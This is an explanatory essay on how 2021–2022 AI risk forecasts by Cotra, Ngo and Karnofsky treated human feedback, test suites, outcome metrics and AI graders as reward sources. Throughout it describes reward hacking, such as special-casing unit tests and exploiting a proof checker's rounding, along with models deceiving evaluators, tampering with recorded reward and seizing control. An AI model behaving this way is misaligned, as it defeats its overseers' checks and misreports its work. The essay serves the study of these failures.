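# What 2021–2022 AI risk forecasts said about automated and outcome-based reward signals

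## The forecasts and the kinds of reward they discuss

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and is adjusted to earn higher rewards in future. In 2021 and 2022, several writers on AI risk forecast that very capable systems, if companies trained them this way, would learn to pursue high rewards against their developers' wishes. The best known forecast is a story about an imaginary company and its model, published in July 2022 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. In August, Richard Ngo of the AI company OpenAI followed with a report for readers who already knew machine learning.

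Much of the misbehaviour that developers have reported since 2024 occurred on coding tasks that software marked automatically, although people often remember the 2021–2022 forecasts as warnings about AI systems that fool human raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests among the typical patterns of this misbehaviour.

### Training on reward

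*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) describes how developers train a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that together turn an input into an output. They give the network, or model, an example of the task and then give its attempt a numerical score, the reward. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent then changes the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. This loop runs millions or billions of times.

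Longer tasks need a little more machinery, which Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, describes. Training proceeds in episodes, and an episode is a string of timesteps. At each timestep the model receives an observation (say, an image of a computer screen) and takes an action (say, a keystroke). A reward arrives at some timesteps and not at others. Training pushes the model to maximise the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode:

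r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards still to come, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count slightly less. If a model types a program in 2,000 keystrokes and receives a single score at the end, that score applies to every keystroke.

In Cotra's story, training with rewards comes last. The company first trains its model to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, then to imitate what a person at a computer would do. When the reward training starts, the model already behaves roughly like someone using a computer, so the rewards shape a worker that is fairly competent to begin with.

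The *reward signal* is the number that training assigns to a model's behaviour and pushes the model to increase, and the *grader* is whatever produces that number. A 9 from a careful expert changes the network in the same way as a 9 from a faulty script, because the training update doesn't depend on where the number came from.

Expert judgement is slow, though, and training consumes a great many scores, so developers usually put a second network between the people and the model. Wang and colleagues describe the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a network that gives any answer a single score, so that its scores reproduce the choices people made. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model:

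probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of two points means that people should choose A about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to raise the reward model's score, minus a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of itself. In symbols, training maximises the average of r(x, y) − β·KL, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from the earlier version's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Despite the procedure's name, people don't need to look at most of the answers scored in this last stage. The term *human feedback* covers both direct ratings and ratings that pass through a reward model.

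*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences. *Reward hacking* is gaining high reward by exploiting that mismatch. *Reward tampering* is changing the machinery that computes or records the reward, for instance by editing the file that holds the scores. These definitions apply whether a person or a program does the grading, so the terms alone do not show which kind of grader an author had in mind.

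### Four kinds of grader

Suppose a developer trains a model to write a program that plans routes for a courier firm's vans. The reward could come from four different sources.

| Grader | How the score comes about | A bad program that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | An experienced programmer reads the code, tries it out and marks it from 1 to 10 | Tidy code with a serious fault that the programmer overlooks |
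| Programmatic check | A fixed script runs the code on 50 sets of addresses and reports the share of correct routes | Code that detects those 50 sets and returns stored answers |
| Outcome metric | The firm uses the program for a month, and the fall in its fuel bill is the reward | Routes that save fuel by leaving out remote customers |
| AI grader | A second language model compares the code with written criteria and returns a mark | Code whose comments vouch for its quality and sway the second model |

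Programmatic checks also include compilers, game scores and proof checkers. Researchers now call training on them "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". Wang and colleagues argue that such rewards are narrow, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lucky guess the same mark as a sound derivation. They are responding to the common assumption that these rewards resist hacking because they are objective. Researchers also call these checkers "outcome-based", meaning that they assess the final answer to a problem rather than the reasoning behind it. In the table, "outcome metric" has a different meaning: a measured result in the world, such as profit or the efficiency of a chip the model has designed.

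Real training usually mixes the four kinds of reward. The programmer in the table may run the 50 tests and award a 9 because the code passes them all. The reward signal then comes from a person, but it still misses any bugs that the tests miss. Cotra compares this to a job where a worker's reward may come from the boss's opinion, while the boss relies heavily on sales volume. The 2021 article describes a similar mixture. Human evaluators give the approval, but in one of Cotra's examples they approve of a financial-advice model when it makes its customers a lot of money, and the model may learn to put customers into Ponzi schemes whose returns look excellent.

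A reward model mixes the categories in another way, because it scores answers automatically but is fitted to human ratings. The people may have picked the worse answer, or the network may imitate their choices badly on answers unlike any they saw. Its use of human ratings also distinguishes it from an AI judge. Wang and colleagues explain that with an AI judge, the target becomes another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and biases.

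A person wrote the courier firm's test script too, but that does not make the script human feedback, because no one judges the particular program the model produced. A workable rule is to classify a grader by who or what scores a given piece of work, and then to ask what that grader relied on. The second step is important for texts in which "human evaluators" look at results they did not measure themselves.

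### The texts

The earliest of them is Cotra's article of 21 September 2021, a guest post on Cold Takes, the blog of Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky. It explains to general readers why a model that performs well in training might still have dangerous aims. Cotra asks them to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can rely only on tests they devise themselves, which honest applicants, flatterers and schemers could all pass.

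*Without specific countermeasures* is much longer and more technical. In its scenario, an imaginary company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do the remote work of a scientist or engineer. Cotra calls the training strategy human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), and its most straightforward version "baseline HFDT". Alex acquires *situational awareness*, the ability to use knowledge about itself, its training and its overseers when it acts. It then comes to "play the training game", making its behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding the designers' intent whenever that raises reward. After Magma releases many copies into the world, they eventually seize control. Cotra wrote the piece partly because many researchers and executives at AI companies did not seem to think such training was likely to lead to a takeover, and it sets out the reasoning for them to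 examine. A fuller copy has appendices that answer objections and qualify the main text.

Ngo's August 2022 report, *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, is a concise introduction for people familiar with machine learning. Following Cotra, it walks through one illustrative training process. Ngo later revised it with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann into an academic position paper, which ties the argument to published experiments and describes earlier deep-learning accounts, including Ngo's and Cotra's, as very informal. The August version assumes rewards from both human feedback and automated evaluations, while the revision assumes a reward function learned from human feedback. Someone who knows only the revision could easily conclude that the original did not include automated evaluations.

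Karnofsky's *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* restates the case in plain language. He does not claim the argument is original, and he refers readers to Cotra and Ngo for the technical details of how training works.

### Forecasts and simplifying assumptions

These texts contain many forecasts and many assumptions, often in the same paragraph. A forecast is what the author expects to happen. Authors may adopt an assumption without believing it, because holding something fixed makes the rest of the argument easier to follow.

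Cotra's main claim is that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, HFDT keeps working as models grow until they can advance science on their own, and companies take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. Cotra thought the assumption about HFDT plausible enough to deserve close attention. The other two are a starting point for discussing countermeasures. Cotra says outright that belief in them is not the reason for making them, but later warns that they might turn out to be accurate.

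The story's details are even less of a prediction. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run. Alex starts out in a sealed laboratory, then continues training in a world that AI has barely changed. Cotra considered this exact course of events very unlikely, and mainly expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and systems that learn mostly from years of use in the real world. Cotra told the simpler version because it made the argument easier to explain, and because Cotra thought its conclusions would broadly carry over.

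Assumptions of this sort also cover the reward signal. The main text of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* assumes that designated people always control Alex's reward during the laboratory stage. For the period after release, it describes how Alex could seize the data centre and edit the recorded reward directly. An appendix drops the assumption about the laboratory, because computers generate and record the reward there too. Alex might therefore find security holes and bypass the people altogether. Cotra's remarks about which mix of signals companies would use in practice, however, are real expectations and count as forecasts.

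Ngo and colleagues likewise present RLHF as "a concrete model" of how developers might build very general AI. They expect a similar analysis to apply to several related methods that the paper doesn't cover. In his article, Karnofsky considers how things would go if extremely powerful AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, an approach he calls nearcasting.

### How much a mention counts for

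The role an author gives to a grader such as a "test" or "profit" matters much more than whether the text contains those words. There are four possible roles.

An author may have explicitly excluded a kind of reward. Cotra excludes feedback on a model's internal computation from baseline HFDT because developers had not yet used it successfully to train a leading model. An author who never mentions compilers, for example, has not ruled out using them for reward.

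A grader may be *named in passing*, without the argument depending on it. For example, Ngo's August report includes the "test suites" that people use to evaluate alignment in a short list of things a model might come to understand about its own training.

A forecast may assume that its imagined developers actually use a given kind of reward in training. The later version of Ngo's paper assumes this about the reward model.

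A forecast's argument may depend on the judge being mistaken. Karnofsky's article gives the example of asking a model whether relations between men and women were bad before agriculture. The person judging the answer holds a mistaken view, marks the accurate answer down and the false one up, and so trains the model to say what the judge will believe. Without the judge's mistake, the model in this example would get no reward for deceiving anyone.

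A text can rely on the same grader to different degrees, and the grader should be classified by its strongest use. Early in the same article, Karnofsky says only that human judges "may play a significant role" in deciding which answers training encourages. That sentence alone would make them a tentative part of the set-up, but the later example depends on them.

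## How the human-feedback-on-diverse-tasks scenario defines its reward

Near the start of *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra defines human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) as a strategy in which developers train one powerful network to master many hard tasks at once, such as software development, novel-writing, game play and forecasting. They train it by reinforcement learning on human feedback "and other metrics of performance", so the strategy included more than human feedback from the outset. The definition leaves open what the other metrics are, how much of the reward they supply and whether the takeover argument needs them. Cotra addresses these questions in two footnotes, in the description of Alex's training and in an appendix, but a reader could skip most of these passages and still follow the main argument.

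### Why the name mentions only people

Cotra acknowledges in a footnote that the name "human feedback" is inexact. She chose it to highlight that human judgements are central to the training. In practice, she expects developers to train powerful models on a combination of human feedback and automated reward signals, such as whether the AI's code compiled and how much computation it used for the task. Neither of these signals requires a person to judge the work, because a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language and the company's servers can log the computation.

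In the same footnote, Cotra explains that she focused on human feedback because machine-learning researchers disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Many of them already agreed that fully automated reward signals carried a high risk of misalignment, meaning AI systems whose aims differ from their developers', but they were mostly optimistic about human feedback. Cotra thought that adding human feedback was better than full automation, but that the default version of it was still highly dangerous. She gave compilers only a footnote because the risk of automated signals was less disputed, not because she trusted them.

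Cotra had explained this ranking in more detail about nine months earlier in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, part of a call for research proposals, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021). Suppose a company trains a very capable model to maximise quarterly profit. The easiest way to achieve a high profit figure may be to steal money, manipulate the record-keepers into reporting impossible profits, or capture the industry's regulators so that the company can sell shoddy goods. People who inspect the model's actions can at least mark down blatant theft and reward the model for explaining why a plan is good.

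But evaluators can't penalise bad behaviour they don't understand. A clever enough model might sign financial contracts so convoluted that nobody recognises them as theft. If the evaluators penalise everything they don't understand, the model becomes much less valuable and may lose out to models that other companies train with profit as the reward.

One question Cotra wanted researchers to study is how a model would behave if its reward combined human feedback with an outcome metric, much like the mixture in the 2022 footnote, and the metric rewarded something undesirable that the evaluators couldn't reliably detect. Her example is a negotiation game in which the model can get the most money by lying, and keeps that reward when the evaluators miss the lie.

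She returned to rewards for saving computation in a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*. She imagined a model that writes code on a limited computing budget and earns reward for good results and for experiments that use little computation. The model could charge extra computation to another team's budget, run better experiments and still appear to have used little. An interview from the following year can't settle what the 2022 text meant, but it shows how easily she moved between the two kinds of grader. The evaluators in her example are wrong about how much computation the model used, and flattery plays no part in their mistake.

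### What falls outside the strategy

In the next footnote, Cotra lists other ways companies might build AI powerful enough to transform the world: chaining together many small, specialised models by hand, programming the AI directly without any training, or using "100% automated reward signals". A company that trained its model on nothing but tests and scores would not be following HFDT as she defines it. She sets aside only the exclusive use of automated reward, and does so to define her subject. She can't have excluded it for being safer, because she regarded full automation as the worse option.

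Cotra gives no percentage of human-scored episodes that training must reach to count as HFDT, so the exact boundary is unclear. She calls human judgements central, expects human feedback to be "especially important" and to play an essential role, and later remarks that much of Alex's reward comes from human evaluations. "Much" seems to refer to the volume of human feedback, but the other phrases could equally refer to its influence. If Magma ran a million training episodes and software scored 950,000 of them, the 50,000 scored by people might still matter a great deal if those ratings determined whether Alex lies or breaks the law, while the automatic scores only taught it to program.

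In the looser description of baseline HFDT, designers choose tasks and reward signals that get Alex to behave in ways people judge desirable, based on inspecting its actions and the outcomes. This allows people to choose the reward signal while software produces every individual score. For example, Magma's engineers could adopt a test suite, look at the programs Alex writes under it, and keep the suite because they like those programs. Taken alone, the description would even allow a training run with no human ratings, which only the footnote about full automation rules out.

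Cotra's baseline excludes feedback on a model's internal computation, as well as advanced techniques, such as debate, that aim to let humans supervise models more capable than themselves. Neither is a kind of automatic test. She leaves both out because nobody had yet trained a leading model with them.

The baseline combines four existing techniques: predicting the next word or image, imitating people, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning from automated rewards. Cotra notes that automated rewards have a longer history than human feedback, and that developers have used them to train many bots that play video games. She also expects Alex, as part of its everyday work automating machine-learning research, to write automated reward signals for other models and the web pages where human evaluators enter their ratings.

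### The five example tasks

Cotra describes five tasks that baseline HFDT might include and the rewards Magma could attach to them. She begins each with "maybe", so they are only illustrations. The table groups the components of these rewards by who or what grades them.

| Task | Human judgement | Programmatic check | Outcome metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult maths problems | How close the answer is to correct | How quickly Alex produces it | None |
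| Games such as chess, StarCraft and poker | Whether the play looks sensible or intelligent to experts | Score in the game; probability of winning | None |
| Writing software | Bugs that reviewers find; style and good practice | How efficiently the code runs; bugs that an interpreter or compiler catches | None |
| Answering questions | Whether evaluators believe the answer is truthful or helpful; penalties for overconfidence | None | None |
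| Business advice | Whether the ideas sound reasonable and promising; penalties for illegal or immoral plans | None | How well things go when people act on the advice |

People do some of the grading in every row, but only question answering relies on them alone. It is a little surprising that Cotra leaves correctness in maths to human judgement, since competition problems often have a definite answer that a program could compare with Alex's. The maths reward also depends on speed, which a program could easily measure. Cotra says speed might mean time, computation, the amount of human help or the number of lines in a proof.

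Cotra's software example is the closest of her examples to the coding tasks on which developers have since reported so much misbehaviour. A machine measures how efficiently the code runs, an interpreter or compiler catches some of the bugs, and people look for the rest and judge the style. She doesn't mention a test suite, which would catch different faults from a compiler. For example, a compiler will reject a route planner with a missing bracket but accept one that sends every van to the wrong town. Tests with known answers would expose the second program, but in Cotra's version that job falls to the human reviewers.

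When Alex plays games, Magma might show it an opportunity to cheat without its opponent noticing, then give it much less reward for winning that way than for losing honestly. A reward based only on the game's result would favour cheating. Cotra's example therefore includes both the possibility that an automatic score rewards the wrong behaviour and a correction from outside the game.

The business task is harder to classify than it appears in the table. Magma could measure how well things go by a figure in the accounts, which would be an outcome metric, or by somebody's impression after six months. An impression would still be human grading, done later and with more information.

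No row includes another AI model as a grader. But earlier, when describing training, Cotra lists human judgements, a game engine and "outputs of other models" as possible sources of reward. She doesn't say what those other models do. They might be reward models that imitate human ratings, or AI graders that assess the work independently.

### When evaluators defer to a program

Cotra explains that, despite the scenario's name, Alex's rewards need not come solely from people who look at its actions and decide how they feel about them. Evaluators might sometimes "defer entirely to an automated reward", such as using the game score to assess how well Alex plays a game.

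If the evaluators always used the game's score as the reward, training would run the same way without them, and the reward would in effect be a programmatic check. But Cotra adds that the evaluators may also care about other things, such as whether Alex cheats, in which case they can overrule the score.

A small example shows how the veto works. Suppose a game gives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and that evaluators who catch Alex cheating replace its 1 with −1. If they catch a share p of the cheating, a dishonest win earns on average

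(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

When Alex would otherwise lose, cheating raises its expected reward if the evaluators catch fewer than half the cases. If they catch cheating with probability p = 0.8, a dishonest win has an expected reward of −0.6, and at p = 0.3 it has an expected reward of 0.4. The score is the same for fair and dishonest wins, so how often Alex gains from cheating depends on how vigilant the evaluators are.

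Cotra illustrates this kind of deference with a boss who relies on sales volume. A salesperson can get an undeserved good review from this boss either by charming them or by booking orders that customers will cancel next month. The second method can work even if the boss is immune to charm. The comparison suits partial reliance better than complete deference, because a boss who reads the sales figures has their own opinion and can ask where the numbers came from, whereas nobody questions a game's score when it goes straight into the training update.

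People can also change a score after the fact. In one of the simple safety measures Cotra considers, Magma's researchers look for bad behaviour that accidentally earned a positive reward and replace that reward with a large negative one. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, she applied this to automatic tests. In her example, a model finds the unit tests that its developers use to check its code, writes special cases to pass them and receives a positive reward. The next day, the developers notice that the code doesn't work and make the reward negative. Human judgement stays central in one clear sense as long as people can overrule the scores that software produces.

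In a footnote to Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra specifies that the designated people who control Alex's reward in the laboratory "either deliver reward directly or write code that delivers reward". Her references to the humans who determine Alex's rewards may therefore include programmers who write scoring scripts. Readers who assume that every such reference in the main text means a rater could overestimate how much of the grading she assigned to raters.

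### The restatement in the appendix

In an appendix on Cold Takes about what would change her mind, Cotra says most plainly that her conclusion covers mixed rewards. If developers keep training more and more powerful systems on diverse tasks with "a variety of human feedback and automated rewards", she expects an AI takeover eventually, even if they test for unintended behaviour and modify the training to eliminate it. In the next sentence she refers to this path as scaling up baseline HFDT, so the two descriptions are interchangeable, at least in this passage.

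A prediction about a reward that combines human and automated signals doesn't show what each part contributes. Someone could believe that the human part leads to a takeover and that the automated part makes no difference. Cotra probably didn't believe this, given her view of fully automated reward, but she doesn't argue the point in this passage.

A thought experiment later in the same appendix describes the sort of evidence that would reassure her. Researchers first show that a model can recognise the colour red. They then plan to reward it whenever it approaches a red object, but predict that it will approach purple objects instead, because training produces that behaviour more naturally. They turn out to be right, and they repeat such successes many times in different domains. A program could apply the reward rule in this experiment, and the model could learn the wrong behaviour without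 any evaluator making a mistake. She doubts that researchers can predict the particular ways in which training will miss the behaviour that earns the most reward, and this doubt applies whether the reward comes from a colour detector or a human evaluator.

### Grounds for remembering a forecast about people

People have good reasons to remember the scenario as a warning about fooling human raters. The strategy's name includes "human feedback" and nothing about programs. In the summary, Cotra writes that Magma trains Alex to behave safely "at least as assessed by human evaluators", and she attributes the rewards for deceit to systematic errors in human judgement.

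Her summary table lists winning games and proving theorems among the sources of reward in the laboratory, but the dishonest entries beside them all involve people. Alex cultivates an image of friendliness, tells people what they want to hear and manipulates them into overrating its work. The laboratory column has no entry for exploiting a bug in a game or passing an automatic check without doing the task. Someone who read only the summary would learn that Alex can earn reward from scores but could easily miss that it might game them.

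In the main text, Cotra keeps to this pattern when she explains why deceit would benefit Alex, and mostly keeps to it in her proposed remedies. Of the six simple safety measures she discusses, one is to improve the quality of feedback, for example by hiring more thoughtful and better-informed people. Another is to have Alex justify its choices, so that people evaluate the justification along with the choice. She does suggest telling Alex not to cheat in a game instead of simply telling it to win, but she never proposes better tests or a more reliable scoring program. To train a model like Alex right away, she says, a team would need, among other things, enough money to hire "a huge amount of human labor" to generate and evaluate tasks.

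Although all this is strong evidence of emphasis, it gives little reason to think she excluded anything, because she attributes the emphasis to a disagreement among researchers about human feedback.

### Where each grader stands

Human judgement plays the largest role in defining the reward. Cotra's argument depends on evaluators making mistakes, because without those mistakes Alex would lose most of the opportunities she describes to gain reward through deceit.

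The training assumed in the scenario includes programmatic checks. Cotra expects real developers to use them, counts automated reward among the baseline techniques, and allows evaluators to let a program score a whole task. In the passages that define the reward, Cotra excludes automated reward only when it is the sole source, and does not make the takeover depend on a faulty check.

The assumed training also uses outcome metrics, though there is less evidence of this for the laboratory stage, mainly the business-advice example. Cotra gives these metrics a larger role after release, when copies of Alex do research and earn money in the outside world.

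AI graders are mentioned at most in passing, in the phrase "outputs of other models", which could equally describe an ordinary reward model.

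## What the forecasts said about tests, game scores and other programmatic checks

Cotra and Ngo both expected companies to use programmatic checks in training and considered them risky, but neither explained the reasons at length. In the August 2022 report, Ngo briefly claims that hard-coded rewards, which follow a formula the designers write in advance, easily encourage undesirable behaviour, and that human feedback avoids the most obvious mistakes. For the first claim, Ngo cites a list of examples from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In the revised paper, Ngo and colleagues keep both claims, writing that many agents with hard-coded rewards learn to exploit them and that rewards learned from people help to avoid the most obvious mistakes. They then describe a case in which the people giving feedback made the mistake.

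Cotra ranked the two kinds of reward the same way, but her most detailed argument for that ranking was about quarterly profit, a measured outcome quite different from a compiler or a game score. The forecasts were written as if readers already accepted that automated reward is dangerous, so anyone who doubted that a simple scoring program could go badly wrong had to read the cited sources.

### DeepMind's list of loopholes

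*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes about 60 cases in which an AI system satisfied the literal wording of its objective without doing what the designers wanted. It draws on older lists and contributions from other researchers.

In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the block. Lifting and placing the block is difficult, so the arm learned to flip it upside down, which raised its bottom face just as well. A better formula would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but such conditions are easy to forget. Anyone watching would have seen that the arm had not stacked the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues count this in favour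 of human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognise a finished task than to define one.

In another case, the designers of the boat-racing game Coast Runners wanted the boat to finish quickly, but gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. These extra rewards, called shaping rewards, help a system that would otherwise learn nothing until it first crossed the finish line. The boat learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

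Krakovna and colleagues note that shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designers give every position s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Take γ = 1 and a loop through positions worth 0, 10 and 20, then back to 0. The boat earns 10, then 10, then −20, so a full circle earns nothing. The green blocks had no such balancing penalty, and every circle added to the total.

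Some of the examples involve faults in the simulated world rather than in the scoring formula. One simulated robot was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. Krakovna and colleagues think such cases are relevant outside simulators too, because the designers had made an assumption without noticing it. They could do the same with a real traffic system, for instance by assuming that its routing software has no security flaws.

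The list shows that loopholes occur in many kinds of task, but not how often, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened. It also only partly supports ranking human feedback above automation, since it includes a simulated hand that fooled its human evaluators by hovering between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp. None of the examples compares the two kinds of reward on the same task.

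### Abrupt shifts in more capable agents

Krakovna and colleagues also predicted that mistakes in the reward should matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one misses. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, about half a year before Cotra's scenario appeared.

They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic with population data from Austin, Texas, the blood glucose of a patient with type 1 diabetes, and Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies. They trained agents on each flawed reward, known as the proxy, and measured the agents' behaviour with a "true" reward that expressed the designers' aims. They repeated this with networks of different sizes. The largest network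 was between a hundred and ten thousand times bigger than the smallest, depending on the setting.

The proxies had three types of flaw: some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity from the one intended, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Type of flaw | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
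|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Proportions | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Proportions | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of journey time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counted only near the merge | Area | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | Proportions | No | No |
| Epidemic | No allowance for political cost | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
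| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Proportions | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | Quantity | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk alone, without the cost of treatment | Quantity | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, suddenly in four of those five. Using the wrong proportions lowered it in one case out of four, and using the wrong quantity lowered it in three out of four, but nine cases are too few to draw much from the difference.

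The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a side road. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy pays for high average speed. Suppose that 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one car controlled by the agent is waiting to join. (These figures are only an illustration.) If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops on the side road for good, the average is

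(20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6

The proxy therefore gives stopping a higher score, even though the stopped car's passengers never arrive. Smaller networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size learned to stop.

Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. At some level of capability, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops sharply. Someone who had studied only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging sensibly and had little warning of what the larger ones would do. Checking that the proxy usually agreed with the true reward wouldn't have helped much either, because the two were strongly correlated in most cases.

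Besides size, longer training and finer control could also lower the true reward. In Riverraid, training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, but the true reward eventually fell. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same.

Some of the results are less alarming than the totals suggest. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened social-distancing rules before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. This was counted as a failure because the public may resent restrictions when few people seem to be ill, but a health official might well prefer that policy. In Riverraid, larger agents penalised for shooting flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more points than smaller ones, so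 the flawed reward did no harm. But a few of the agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could collect reward for surviving without shooting.

Pan and colleagues designed all nine rewards to be flawed, so five failures out of nine don't show how often a careful designer would go wrong. The agents were also small, specialised networks that found their strategies by trial and error. Cotra's forecast is about a model that understands what its designers want and knowingly does something else, which none of these agents could do.

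The study influenced Ngo's paper more directly. Ngo and colleagues cite it to support their expectation that rewards will become harder to specify correctly as AI systems take on more complex tasks and get better at reward hacking. This forecast covers programmatic checks too, since it isn't limited to human graders, but the hypothetical examples that follow are about outcomes such as money and popularity.

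### A proof checker that accepted 2 = 3

Theorem proving is the forecasters' most surprising example, because mathematical proof seems like the one area where a program should be able to grade reliably. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample et al., 2022) describes a system that proves equations and inequalities in several environments. One of these, Equations, gives the model 219 elementary rules, such as A + B = B + A. The model picks a rule, the environment applies it, and they repeat this until nothing remains to prove. Even showing that (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps.

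To save effort, the environment automatically accepted any purely numerical step that a calculation could confirm, such as 5 < (−3)². Early versions allowed approximate calculations, and the model learned to exploit the rounding errors. It reached 100% accuracy and could prove any statement, including false ones.

Its proof that 2 = 3 relied on the exponential function, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. To prove that two numbers are equal, it is therefore enough to prove that their exponentials are equal. By applying this idea repeatedly, the model reduced 2 = 3 to the claim that

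exp(−exp(exp(2))) = exp(−exp(exp(3)))

The left side is about e to the power of −1,618 and the right side is far smaller. Both are too small for the software to store, so it rounded both to 0.0, treated them as equal and accepted the proof.

In another proof, the model derived 0 ≠ 0. The cosine of π/2 is exactly zero, but the software calculated it as about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Repeated square roots raised this to roughly 0.0094, large enough for the environment to treat it as nonzero. A number whose root is nonzero is itself nonzero, so the model derived cos(π/2) ≠ 0. It then applied the correct rule that cos(π/2) = 0, which turned this into 0 ≠ 0. Lample and colleagues fixed the problem by allowing automatic calculation only for fractions and whole numbers, which a computer can handle exactly.

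A person would reject "2 = 3" at a glance, but the same trick could also have proved a plausible-looking false identity. A reviewer who read only the statement would have had no reason to object.

A footnote in Ngo's August report cites these bugs and distinguishes them from reward tampering. The theorem prover found inputs that the checker handled wrongly but did not alter the checker's code or records, so this is a case of reward hacking.

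### Why the evidence stayed at the edge of the argument

In a footnote near the end of her scenario, Cotra cites DeepMind's list and the study by Pan and colleagues as part of the "plenty of empirical evidence" that models find unintended ways to maximise reward. She uses this evidence to show that people draw opposite conclusions from it, not to argue that a takeover is likely. Those who fear a takeover see such cases as warning signs. Others reply that the behaviour has been mostly harmless and that developers can easily correct it with human feedback or with adversarial training, which means creating situations that tempt the model to misbehave and penalising it when it does. Cotra accepts this description of the record so far. Since human feedback is offered here as a remedy for flawed automated rewards, it makes sense that she focuses on whether it works.

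She also doubted that researchers could learn much about her scenario from experiments on the models of the time. In an appendix on Cold Takes, she imagines aliens who know that a human spaceship will arrive in ten years and experiment on mice to learn whether the humans will conquer them. Cotra calls the comparison deliberately extreme, but says she takes it more seriously than most machine-learning researchers seem to. On this view, the examples of circling boats and flipped blocks would be weak evidence about her scenario, whatever kind of grader was used.

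### Proofs, tests and the difference between them

Cotra is more hopeful about checking in one passage of the appendices. She considers requiring Alex to justify its actions, for example with an "easily-checkable proof" of a theorem it claims to have discovered, or a demonstration of a new physical effect. She expects this to work well in areas like maths and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are "unusually cheap and decisive". In policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology, evaluators would have to rely on softer evidence, so Alex could earn reward for a persuasive but wrong argument.

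The passage is about helping human evaluators, and Cotra doesn't specify whether a person or a program would check the proof. Still, software can check a proof, so her optimism seems to extend to at least one programmatic check. It doesn't necessarily extend to tests of computer code. These are also automatic and give a clear answer, but a test suite and a proof checker give very different guarantees.

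A checker is *sound* if it never accepts something false. When a sound proof checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true, no matter what system wrote the proof. The early Equations environment was unsound because of rounding, and exact arithmetic fixed that. Soundness doesn't guarantee that the theorem is the one the designers cared about, so a model that may choose its own theorems could collect reward for proving trivial ones.

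A test suite can work perfectly and still accept a faulty program, because it covers only some of the possible inputs. If a program fails on a share q of all inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ

A route planner that fails on 1% of address lists has about a 60% chance of passing 50 tests, but less than a 1% chance of passing 500. Adding tests is therefore a good way to catch ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't help against a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers. Such a program will pass all 500 tests and may be useless on everything else.

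Cotra doesn't say which side of her division programming falls on. A machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification would clearly belong with mathematics. Test results are as easy to check as she could want, but passing tests show that a program is correct only for the inputs tested. Her confidence in proofs is no evidence that she trusted test suites, nor is it a prediction that models would cheat on them.

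### Bypassing the official channel

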